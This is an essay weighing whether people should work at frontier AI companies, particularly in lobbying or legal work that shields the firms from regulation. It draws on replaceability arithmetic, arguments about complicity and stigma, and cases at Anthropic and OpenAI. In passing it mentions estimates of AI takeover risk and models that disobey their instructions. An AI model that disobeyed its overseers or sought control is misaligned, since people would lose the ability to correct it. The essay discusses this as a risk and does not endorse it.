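**The right to be heard.** US agencies must generally publish proposed rules, invite comments from anyone and consider what they receive. Companies know things about their models that officials don't, so a regulator who never heard from them could easily make avoidable mistakes. But a company's right to speak doesn't oblige any particular person to speak for it. AI companies are also unlikely to go unheard. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

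Companies also supply less published evidence than this defence might suggest. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The method counts citations, so it could miss a company's unpublished test results, which regulators may need most.

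The argument from the right to representation is most persuasive for court cases, where a company may face penalties and can't get a fair hearing without a lawyer. It does much less to justify a campaign to change the law.

### Does the work weaken the rule?

The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture, wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions, so capture is a reasonable worry, but that doesn't show it has happened.

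Research on how much companies influence rules is mixed. In the literature that Tran and colleagues review, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence on agency rules. Later work by Yackee and others, with better data, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did have disproportionate influence. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments, especially from well-resourced groups, only to reject them. A survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If AI regulators are similar, a researcher who supplies the measurements for a company's comment may influence regulators more than the person who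 submits it.

These studies concern agencies that write detailed rules under existing laws. Most of the dispute over frontier AI concerns the laws themselves, and there the industry has both won and lost. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026 the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI lobbied him to, and Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, an opinion piece, accuses Anthropic of watering down bills. It is hard to tell how much the companies' work contributed to any of these results, since a governor may veto a bill he already disliked.

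The effect of one job also depends on how close the rule is to passing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Wiblin points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and that tough AI rules don't have that much support. Butler and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who also spoke on the December panel, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. A lobbyist hired to block a strict federal bill in 2027 may therefore change very little. A lobbyist working on a state bill with an undecided governor could change a lot, and so could a lawyer who writes the pre-emption clause for a federal bill that passes.

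Work that protects AI companies from regulation probably weakens some rules, though one employee's contribution is usually small and uncertain. That doesn't defeat the argument for refusing, because if a law would prevent a catastrophe, even a slightly better chance of passing it is worth a lot.

### Does a refusal reduce the work?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the job equally well. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, taking the job saves only one extra life a week. People can use the same reasoning to excuse harmful work, by arguing that the company will hire another lobbyist and so refusing achieves nothing.

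80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found, once used this reasoning as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs and later apologised for presenting it too simply. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) accepts that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but says nobody knows how much smaller. Even if the impact is half as large, a very harmful job can still do great harm. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and the person who got the offer was probably the best candidate. The replacement also leaves or passes up another job, which matters here because an AI company does more damage if it hires its second choice away from a safety campaign than from a bank.

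A calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the company refills the role, *a* the amount of shielding work you would produce and *b* the amount your replacement would produce. Refusing then removes, on average:

*p*(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The left-hand term covers the case where the company hires someone else and loses only the difference between your work and theirs. The right-hand term covers the case where the post stays unfilled and the company loses all the work you would have done. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

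| Situation | *a* | *b* | *p* | Work removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker replacement, post very likely refilled | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Same replacement, post hard to fill | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| More zealous replacement, post very likely refilled | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.08 |

The top row totals 0.28 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1), so refusing removes more than a quarter of the work even with a 90% chance of a nearly equal replacement. The bottom row shows that refusing can also backfire. If someone who believes in the work replaces someone who would have done it reluctantly, the company ends up with more work shielding it from regulation than before.

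80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that the replaceability defence is weak for AI companies, because a job offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. The point about offers concerns skill, though, and a less skilled but more enthusiastic lobbyist could still produce more.

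#### The market version

The calculation so far covers a single vacancy. But the person who fills it may leave another job, and a refusal can affect hiring across a whole occupation. Economists describe such effects with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in the number of workers or jobs when the wage changes by 1%. Here εD is the elasticity of employers' demand and εS is the elasticity of workers' supply, both expressed as positive numbers.

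When one person withdraws from the occupation, employers have one worker too few at the old wage, so the wage rises slightly. The rise attracts other people, in proportion to εS, and leads employers to give up some positions, in proportion to εD. It stops when the newcomers and the abandoned positions together account for the missing worker. The lasting fall in employment per person withdrawn is therefore:

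εD / (εS + εD)

If demand has an elasticity of 1 and supply 0.5, one withdrawal removes 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, of a job. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and supply 2, it removes 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2. These figures are also illustrations, and 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* warns that economists know little about the elasticities of particular industries. The fractions are averages. Most single withdrawals change nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to drop a post.

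That analysis suggests less than half a job per person in fields with transferable skills, such as banking and consultancy, and close to a whole job in very specialised ones. Lobbying is probably in the first group. A lobbyist who knows how a committee works can work for a drug company one year and an AI company the next, so a modest pay rise should attract newcomers. Companies can also hire outside help when they need it. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, looked for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress in December 2026. Trade groups such as the CCIA do much of the same work for many companies at once.

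Very few people could replace a leading researcher, and training more takes years. This scarcity can make a refusal more effective, but a company that can't do without the skill will also pay almost any wage for it. Demand is then inelastic, so the formula gives a smaller fall in employment, because the company outbids another employer and fills the post. The company loses nearly a whole job only when no suitable person exists at any wage. Some lobbyists are hard to replace too, and a former aide who is close to the senator drafting the bill may be harder to replace than a competent engineer.

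Refusing to work for an AI company may do little to reduce the work that shields it from regulation, because the people who do most of that work are probably fairly easy to replace. A leading researcher is much harder to replace but spends most of the week on other things, so their refusal would slow model development more than it would weaken the company's lobbying. That would satisfy Elmore and others who want to stop frontier development. But a researcher who objects only to the company's politics would be giving up a whole job to remove a few days of shielding work a year.

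### Does the refuser give up something more valuable?

The most obvious loss from refusing is money, which can do good. In MacAskill's example, a graduate could earn $50,000 a year as a doctor in the developing world, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative career and give away two-thirds. He argues that she will usually help more people by giving, and that this often remains true when the well-paid career is "morally controversial", as in the arms or petrochemical industries. He doesn't extend the argument to work he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing or child trafficking.

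A lobbyist could use the same defence only if they did no more damage than a replacement would, or if they donated so much that the good clearly exceeded the extra damage. Few people give away two-thirds of their income. Anyone who planned to would also have to decide whether to fund groups campaigning for the law they were paid to weaken.

People who refuse may also lose the kind of influence that OpenAI staff used to win commitments on the company's political activities. But the job they take instead may be very useful. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs grants for AI governance at the funder Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that most of the institutions AI needs don't exist yet, including ones to investigate incidents and check companies' safety claims. According to the interview's summary, money is available but people are lacking. Muehlhauser has an interest in recruiting people to the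 projects he funds, but policy lawyers and lobbyists have skills that such institutions would need.

A specialist with a good alternative job therefore gives up little except pay. Someone early in a career may give up more, because a few years at a frontier company can provide knowledge and contacts that are hard to get elsewhere.

### Complicity

Many people believe they shouldn't take part in a wrong even if their part makes no difference. 80,000 Hours' 2015 article gives the example that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is just about to do it. The organization's career review takes the same view of AI jobs. If you believe the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case against doing it yourself, even if someone else certainly would.

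The case is especially relevant to lobbying because many people share the work. An executive chooses the goal, a researcher supplies measurements, a lawyer drafts the clause and a lobbyist takes it to Congress. The clause might survive even if any one of them refused to take part. If people were responsible only for the difference they each made, perhaps none of them would be responsible for a result they all worked to achieve. Philosophers commonly answer that people who knowingly join a shared project bear some responsibility for what it does, even if their own contribution made no difference.

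In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Antonin (2026) tells fellow engineers that people should admit out loud when their answer is the salary or "someone worse would replace me", and insists that every act carries responsibility.

Another version of the argument concerns the worker's integrity. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and has a job offer from a factory that makes them. If George declines, a much more zealous chemist will take the job and produce more weapons. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to decline, because the job would violate his deepest commitments.

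The most serious objection is that George protects his integrity while others bear the harm. The people the weapons might kill would want him to take the job and work slowly. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for it, so working for an immoral organisation can't always be wrong. MacAskill also argues that the appeal to integrity may be mistaken. If George is really committed to reducing harm, and taking the job would reduce it, then integrity gives him no reason to refuse.

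However, few lobbyists resemble Schindler. MacAskill's defence relies partly on the harm being an unintended side effect, but work that protects companies from regulation is often meant to weaken a rule. A lobbyist who followed Schindler's example would have to do the job badly on purpose and deceive the employer. A product engineer can more plausibly call the company's lobbying a side effect of the work, so complicity is a better reason to refuse a lobbying job than an engineering one.

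Still, people can be complicit only in something wrong. A lobbyist who sincerely believes a bill would do more harm than good doesn't intend harm, and may act with as much integrity as the person who refuses. Sincerity doesn't settle who is right, since people of integrity may act immorally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* observes. The argument therefore works against the objection that someone else would do the job, but not against the objection that the rule is a bad one.

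### Stigma

A specialist who refuses can also signal to others that the work is disreputable. Even if the company fills the post the next day, a public refusal may make the next applicant hesitate or a legislator listen to the company more sceptically. If enough people see the work as shameful, the company must pay more for it. MacAskill notes that controversial careers tend to pay well for this reason, though this doesn't establish whether AI companies already pay such a premium.

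The signal works only if people notice it. A candidate who declines a job without giving a reason looks the same as one who preferred another city. The signal also carries more weight from someone the company wanted to hire, and who might have accepted, than from a campaigner who would never have applied.

The strongest objection is that shame mostly deters people with scruples, while the higher pay attracts people without them. The company may then replace reluctant lobbyists with zealous ones, as in the bottom row of the table. Defenders of the stigma can answer that a less reputable lobbyist is also less persuasive. That may be true when a legislator is undecided, but hardly when the legislator already agrees with the company.

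Stigma also falls on people who don't deserve it, because outsiders who see only the employer's name will blame everyone on a policy team, including those who worked for strict rules. It would be fairer to stigmatize particular tasks, such as writing a clause that cancels state safety laws without comparable replacements. But that would be difficult to enforce, because the public rarely learns who wrote a clause.

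## Can people inside the companies do more good?

Elmore wants everyone at a frontier company to quit, but many people who share her fear of advanced AI have chosen to work at one. They think insiders can reduce the danger in ways outsiders can't. They usually have safety jobs in mind, so their reasons may not apply to lobbyists or company lawyers.

### What insiders can do

The simplest reason to join a frontier company is that safety researchers there can use stronger models and more computing power than they would have elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks this often makes their work better. The company's name can also give their work more influence. In his exchange with Elmore, Cotton-Barratt said that a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have had much less effect on public debate if an unaffiliated group had written it. Elmore thought such papers were toothless and assumed they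 didn't guide Google's strategy.

Insiders also write their companies' safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. 80,000 Hours believes this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies over the following year. California and New York have since required large developers by law to have safety frameworks, so the staff who wrote the early voluntary versions may have helped shape the law.

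But executives can rewrite what their staff have written. The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin criticised the change and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi). *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that in 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez blames competition, because a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. An employee who argues for caution is therefore asking executives to risk losses that other companies may avoid.

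Insiders may see a danger before anyone else and could warn the government. Critics reply that companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and that a new recruit is unlikely to be promoted past the worried people already there. Someone who warns the government may also lose access, so they can probably do it only once. If they wait for evidence that would convince an outsider, they may act too late.

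These objections are a good reason for a junior engineer not to join a company mainly to become a whistleblower. They are less persuasive against a senior researcher who already has access. Rodriguez writes in *It's still up to us in 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to give independent evaluators access to their work and let them test their models. If that access is good enough, the public will depend less on employees for warnings.

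Some people join AI companies to gain career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials for later work. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued for slowing down now and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build the technology as fast and as easily as they can. His career suggests that someone can leave a frontier company, serve in government and still speak bluntly about the risks. It also shows the downside of working at such a company, since at OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT possible.

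A company job can also make it harder to move into public service later. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may distrust former employees, especially those who still own shares. Conversely, experience gained in government can end up serving a company, as when Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration.

The remaining argument for staying is that someone worse would otherwise have the job. Elmore rejects it because she expects the companies to follow their own agenda whoever works there. If she is right, worried staff do little good by staying, though the companies would also suffer little direct damage if those staff left.

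### 80,000 Hours' career review

80,000 Hours gives the most detailed public advice on whether to work at a frontier AI company. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It believes such a company is the best place for some of its readers to work, but that some jobs there may be extremely harmful. It divides the jobs roughly as follows.

| Advice | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Often worth considering | Technical safety research and engineering; information security; designing and carrying out company safety policies; some governance research and advocacy |
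| Avoid, unless you have great trust in the company's leadership | Research and engineering to make models more powerful; business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations |

The division is based on a rule of thumb that people shouldn't do work that mainly speeds up the arrival of transformative AI. 80,000 Hours allows exceptions. Alignment research, for example, may attract investment by making models more useful, but the organisation guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall.

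It also advises people not to join mainly to change the company's culture or decisions. It regards such influence as a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways, and warns that internal complaints and resignations often make no difference or backfire. A high performer who spends almost all their time on the job is more likely to be listened to than a full-time critic. This advice, from an organisation fairly sympathetic to insiders, weakens one of the most common reasons for joining.

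The review draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts. One was about whether people who want to reduce the risks should be open to jobs that make AI more capable, and the other two were follow-ups. The review includes no tallies of the answers, but it quotes one respondent's calculation. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only about 0.02% to the effort to make AI more capable, but might learn enough to lead a new area of safety research.

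80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse unethical work, but doesn't reject it in every case. The calculation also treats a new recruit as an average conference author. Frontier companies hire very selectively and give their researchers far more computing power than most authors have, so the true share is probably larger.

80,000 Hours published the review in June 2023. It decided to update the review in May 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about working for these companies, and it finished the last substantial revision that August. Smaller additions mention later events, such as OpenAI's restructuring dispute in 2025, but the central judgement is more than two years old and predates both the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's draft bill. 80,000 Hours also discloses a possible conflict of interest in a footnote. Holden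 Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The organisation's newer statements are more urgent. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Wiblin told staff at AI companies on 22 October 2026 to ask whether their project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better successors) or to keep it from going badly wrong. If it wasn't, he said, they should move immediately. Unlike the 2024 review, which mostly helps people decide whether to accept a job, Wiblin's advice is for people who already have one. Even a safety job may fail his test if the project is no longer useful enough.

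### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), where he had spent years studying the risks of advanced AI. He was joining Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that his background suited the work and that the work would become more important as AI systems gained influence. He also wanted to learn how frontier development works in practice, having written about it from a distance.

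He concedes a great deal to the other side. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in the disaster. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else may build it anyway. One reader said the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

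In reply to that kind of criticism, Carlsmith says he believes Anthropic does more good than harm because it is unusually likely to share safety research, warn the public or support suitable regulation. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also thinks that a person can do good inside a harmful institution, provided their own work is good. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and many of them might be strengthening governments or non-profits.

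Carlsmith also accepts a related objection, that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. If they all hear the same arguments and depend on the same employer, they may make the same mistakes, and fewer people will be willing to criticise the company. He thinks the job suits him well enough to justify adding to the problem.

He also grants that his project may matter less than it seems, because most of the danger of an AI takeover may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help much with those. He answers that even obedient models could cause a catastrophe if their instructions are flawed, and that the document could affect other dangers, such as people misusing AI to seize power. These replies depend on his skills and task, so they would not justify most other jobs at Anthropic.

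### Does the job change the insider?

Elmore says influence runs almost entirely from the company to the employee. Jason, a commenter on her post, gave a reason to take this seriously. Almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, but that can't be true across a whole group, because whenever one person exerts influence, someone else receives it.

Colleagues can change a person's beliefs with good arguments, but also through friendship and the wish to fit in. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of someone's views is unlikely, because the leading companies show at least some concern about the risks, but it warns that people who correctly think a company is too complacent may gradually become complacent themselves. It advises them to keep friends outside the company and to remember that their colleagues work there partly because they believe in its decisions.

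Money adds to the pressure. Frontier companies often pay in shares and reward people for staying, and 80,000 Hours says this leads some to remain after they think they should leave. Carlsmith plans to live so that he could comfortably quit Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. He points out that outsiders may own AI shares too, as he did before he joined. But a senior insider can make decisions that affect the value of their own shares.

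Carlsmith won't promise that his views will stay the same, because he might learn something that ought to change them. That is reasonable, but it makes corruption hard to detect. An employee who becomes less worried after seeing good evidence will sound much like one who has adapted to a well-paid job. Writing down one's views before joining, as Carlsmith did, at least lets other people compare them with later statements.

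### Can insiders speak freely?

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he accepted the job. Anthropic must approve anything specifically about his work there. He may publish on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications team informally updated. He expects social pressure and confidential information to restrict him somewhat, and would consider a serious loss of freedom a strong reason to leave. A less established recruit probably couldn't get these terms.

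In an online exchange with a critic, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind said that staff at large companies can usually speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only if their employer trusts them not to create embarrassing headlines. The researcher therefore avoids some subjects and thinks audiences should assume that a company's representatives aren't saying everything they think.

The critic thought this misled the public. If researchers believe the race to build superhuman AI is insane but discuss only their promising technical ideas, listeners may conclude that scientists have the danger under control. Companies also use alignment research to justify continuing, so researchers' silence helps them. The critic wanted researchers to mention briefly in every interview that they would prefer the world to stop the race, and to leave and explain why if their company wouldn't allow even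 that.

The researcher replied that the likely punishment was a ban on interviews rather than dismissal, and that interviews were a small part of the job's value. The parts of a large company differ too much for its press rules to show whether its engineers or executives will listen to safety arguments. The critic partly agreed, accepting that a little-known researcher can probably do more by bravely trying to change the company's culture than by speaking in public. So the defence works best for people who have real influence inside the company but little public audience.

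Later evidence suggests that the restraint is widespread. When the research group Palisade published interviews about existential risk in 2026, most of the speakers were former employees. Thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He adds that companies exaggerating the danger for marketing or regulatory capture would hardly discourage their staff from discussing it. That is a fair argument that the warnings are sincere, but the discouragement also means the public hears less from the people who know most.

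Staff may also have less protection than they expect. By early October 2026 OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* reports that, according to the researchers, the company dismissed them in simultaneous meetings but gave each a different, weak reason. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust without saying exactly what it was. The Wall Street Journal traced the firings to a leak investigation. Whatever the true reason, the firings may have discouraged colleagues from sharing safety concerns.

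Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore that people are careful about what they say whenever they deal with a powerful institution. He had the impression that this affects people who want jobs in AI policy more than people who deal with frontier companies. He offered no data, but someone hoping to work for a senator or a federal agency could plausibly avoid sounding extreme. If so, a researcher who leaves a company for a government career may not become much freer to speak. A company lobbyist is probably even less free, because they must satisfy their employer and also stay welcome in the offices they lobby.

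### Do safety staff make the lobbying more credible?

A company that employs respected safety researchers looks more trustworthy when it asks for a law. For example, when Calvin complained about the draft federal bill, among other things, Amodei responded with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, in a reply that thezvi reproduces. The list included strict safeguards against biological misuse that also frustrate legitimate biologists, and holding back its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June 2026, until it had stronger protections against hacking.

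Those measures may have done good, but they don't show whether the bill was well written. A legislator without time to read 50 pages of definitions might still trust it because of the company's record, which safety staff helped to build.

Carlsmith worries that his job will suggest more approval of Anthropic than he feels. He wrote his post partly to prevent this. In it, he said he would probably push harder for some forms of regulation than Anthropic does, though he didn't know the details of its lobbying. His disclaimer will help readers who look it up, but it is unlikely to reach many people in Congress.

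The DeepMind researcher doubted that withdrawing this credibility would achieve much. Even if every alignment researcher who worries about superhuman AI left, companies could present ordinary product work, such as stopping a chatbot from flattering its users, as alignment research, and policymakers might not see the difference. This argument reduces the blame on any one safety researcher, but it also weakens the idea that the company needs safety researchers in order to behave well.

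### Have policy staff changed a company's position on a bill?

Policy staff at a frontier company sometimes work for stricter rules. In May 2025, Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to two unnamed people cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). White House officials were angry. Lobbyists who took part in that campaign were trying to preserve states' power to regulate companies like their own.

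It is much harder to show that such people changed the company's position. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* reports that Amodei published an article the following week calling the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". His staff may have persuaded him, or they may have been carrying out a policy he had already chosen. He also says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than California passed, but this is the company's own account, and it doesn't identify who inside the company pressed for the stronger text.

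The draft federal bill is the clearest recent case of a promised change. Cimino said that, besides the pre-emption language, Anthropic would reconsider the risk thresholds and look for ways to stop developers choosing the most lenient evaluator. But he made these promises after the leak, in response to public criticism. The California senator Scott Wiener had said the draft didn't do enough to protect the public, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. In his first post on the leak, thezvi had urged Anthropic's employees to ask questions about the bill. They may have, but nobody has shown that their questions affected the outcome.

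Anthropic's policy team was also promoting the draft. Its staff had the most direct influence over the bill of any insiders, and they worked at a company unusually sympathetic to regulation, but many safety advocates considered the text they circulated weaker than the existing alternative. Cimino, quoted by thezvi, says some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation. On that view, the staff were looking for the strongest bill that could pass. Thezvi thinks they put the company's business interests and political safety first. The text alone can't settle what they intended, but it does show that people who care about safety can still write a broad pre-emption clause.

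Pressure from other employees is better documented. OpenAI staff, for example, objected to the company's links with Leading the Future. Most of these employees didn't write or lobby for bills as part of their jobs.

### Does the insider argument cover shielding work?

Most of the case for working inside an AI company doesn't apply to lobbyists. A lobbyist has little use for a frontier model's weights or large amounts of computing power, and is unlikely to be among the first to learn that a test has gone wrong. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful AI systems is useful however irresponsible the company is, but that communications work "very much isn't". Lobbying is closer to communications, because its value depends on what the company wants.

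80,000 Hours includes some advocacy among the jobs it favours. It believes that AI companies and their governance staff helped bring about President Biden's executive order on AI. It also warns of a conflict of interest, since these employees help write the rules for their own company and its competitors. The Trump administration has since reversed or rewritten many of Biden's AI policies, so the effects of even successful advocacy may not last.

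The strongest case for an insider in a policy job is that someone less careful would otherwise write the bill. Drafters make many choices that outsiders hardly notice. For example, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Changing either figure would change which companies must comply. A conscientious lawyer could also preserve a state's power to act by changing a few words to narrow a pre-emption clause. Perhaps only a handful of people work on a given clause, so each may matter a good deal, and the calculation about 6,000 conference authors doesn't apply.

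That influence can do harm as easily as good, and outsiders can rarely check which it has done. A lawyer who says the first draft was much worse may be telling the truth, but that draft is usually confidential. Carlsmith's defence requires a person's own work to be good, even if the institution is not. Someone who consistently makes bills stronger than the company would otherwise have accepted can meet that condition, and is not doing shielding work. The defence does not cover a person who mainly weakens bills, even if the same company employs safety researchers.

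Someone might still spend a few years protecting an AI company from regulation to gain contacts for a later job in government, but there may not be enough time. Rodriguez warned in November 2026 that AI could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months if companies hand over AI research to their own models. She may well be wrong about the date, but people who share her view have little reason to do harm now to gain influence in 2030. 80,000 Hours generally recommends trying hard to get the experience somewhere else first, even for people with longer forecasts.

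## What has staff pressure achieved?

Employees who don't work on policy can still try to change a company's politics, and the best-documented attempt was at OpenAI. In spring 2026, staff objected to the company's links with Leading the Future (LTF), the industry super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund. By mid-June, Brockman had told them he had no plans to give it more money.

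### OpenAI staff and Leading the Future

Brockman and his wife Anna had each given LTF $12.5 million, according to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026). LTF told the New York Times in February that another $25 million from them would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. In an interview with WIRED that month, Brockman linked his political donations to OpenAI's founding mission, Obsolete reports. That made it harder to treat the donations as purely private.

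Over the following months, employees raised concerns with OpenAI's global affairs team about the company's links to LTF and some of the company's own policy positions. One employee told the newsletter Transformer that at a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, who runs the team, to clarify the relationship with LTF (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

OpenAI responded in a public post on 1 June. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the post that day. OpenAI denied that it directed LTF and wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". It also said that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

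Some employees welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about LTF. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, pointed out that staff could now show the post to congressional aides. That was a practical gain, because many aides reportedly thought LTF's wishes were OpenAI's.

Transformer disputed parts of the post soon afterwards. People in AI policy believed that Lehane, who had helped set up LTF, had also picked one of its two leaders, the Democratic operative Josh Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when asked. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs LTF's sister organisation Build American AI, had told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader,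 Zac Moffatt.

LTF replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. But that would still mean someone inside the network was making the connection that OpenAI's post told congressional aides not to make. Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter quoted by Obsolete, argued that donations in a "personal capacity" are useful to a company because it can disown them or take credit for them as convenient.

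Days after the post, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. One mocked people who worry about AI, and another posed as an extreme member of that group and posted violent imagery. OpenAI had just publicly condemned this kind of tactic, but that had not stopped people working for the network from using it.

About ten days after the post, Brockman wrote to staff on the company's internal Slack. The New York Times later obtained the message, and *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes it. Brockman said he felt "terrible" that LTF kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction for staff. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the decision became widely known only when the Times reported it on 30 September.

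Some employees also gave their own money to LTF's opponents. The biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman whom LTF was trying to defeat, and to groups backing him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. That was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given LTF. The donations still showed legislators that not everyone at the company shared its president's politics.

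### Did employees make Brockman back down?

According to Lovely's headline, employees forced Brockman's decision. Guardrails Alliance attributed the decision to pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, but it was raising money from the same employees and had a reason to praise them. The best evidence is Brockman's Slack message to staff, sent shortly after they had complained, in which he said he regretted the trouble LTF was causing them.

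The dates complicate this account. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that LTF raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The Brockmans had therefore missed the promised date before staff confronted Lehane in May. Employees may have complained earlier, but Brockman may also have had doubts. He told the Wall Street Journal in May that he disagreed with some of LTF's spending, and a person familiar with the decision reportedly said he had his own concerns about the group.

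Bad publicity probably contributed too. In May WIRED exposed Build American AI's offers to influencers, and journalists were asking OpenAI about the group. The effect of this publicity is hard to separate from that of staff pressure, since employees were reading the same stories. Their complaints most likely helped get a late payment cancelled, but it is too strong to say they forced the cancellation. The words "at this time" also left Brockman free to donate again.

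The decision also had limited effect. LTF kept the first $25 million. Brockman had given another $25 million to Donald Trump's super PAC in 2025, and nothing suggests that staff got him to reconsider that kind of donation.

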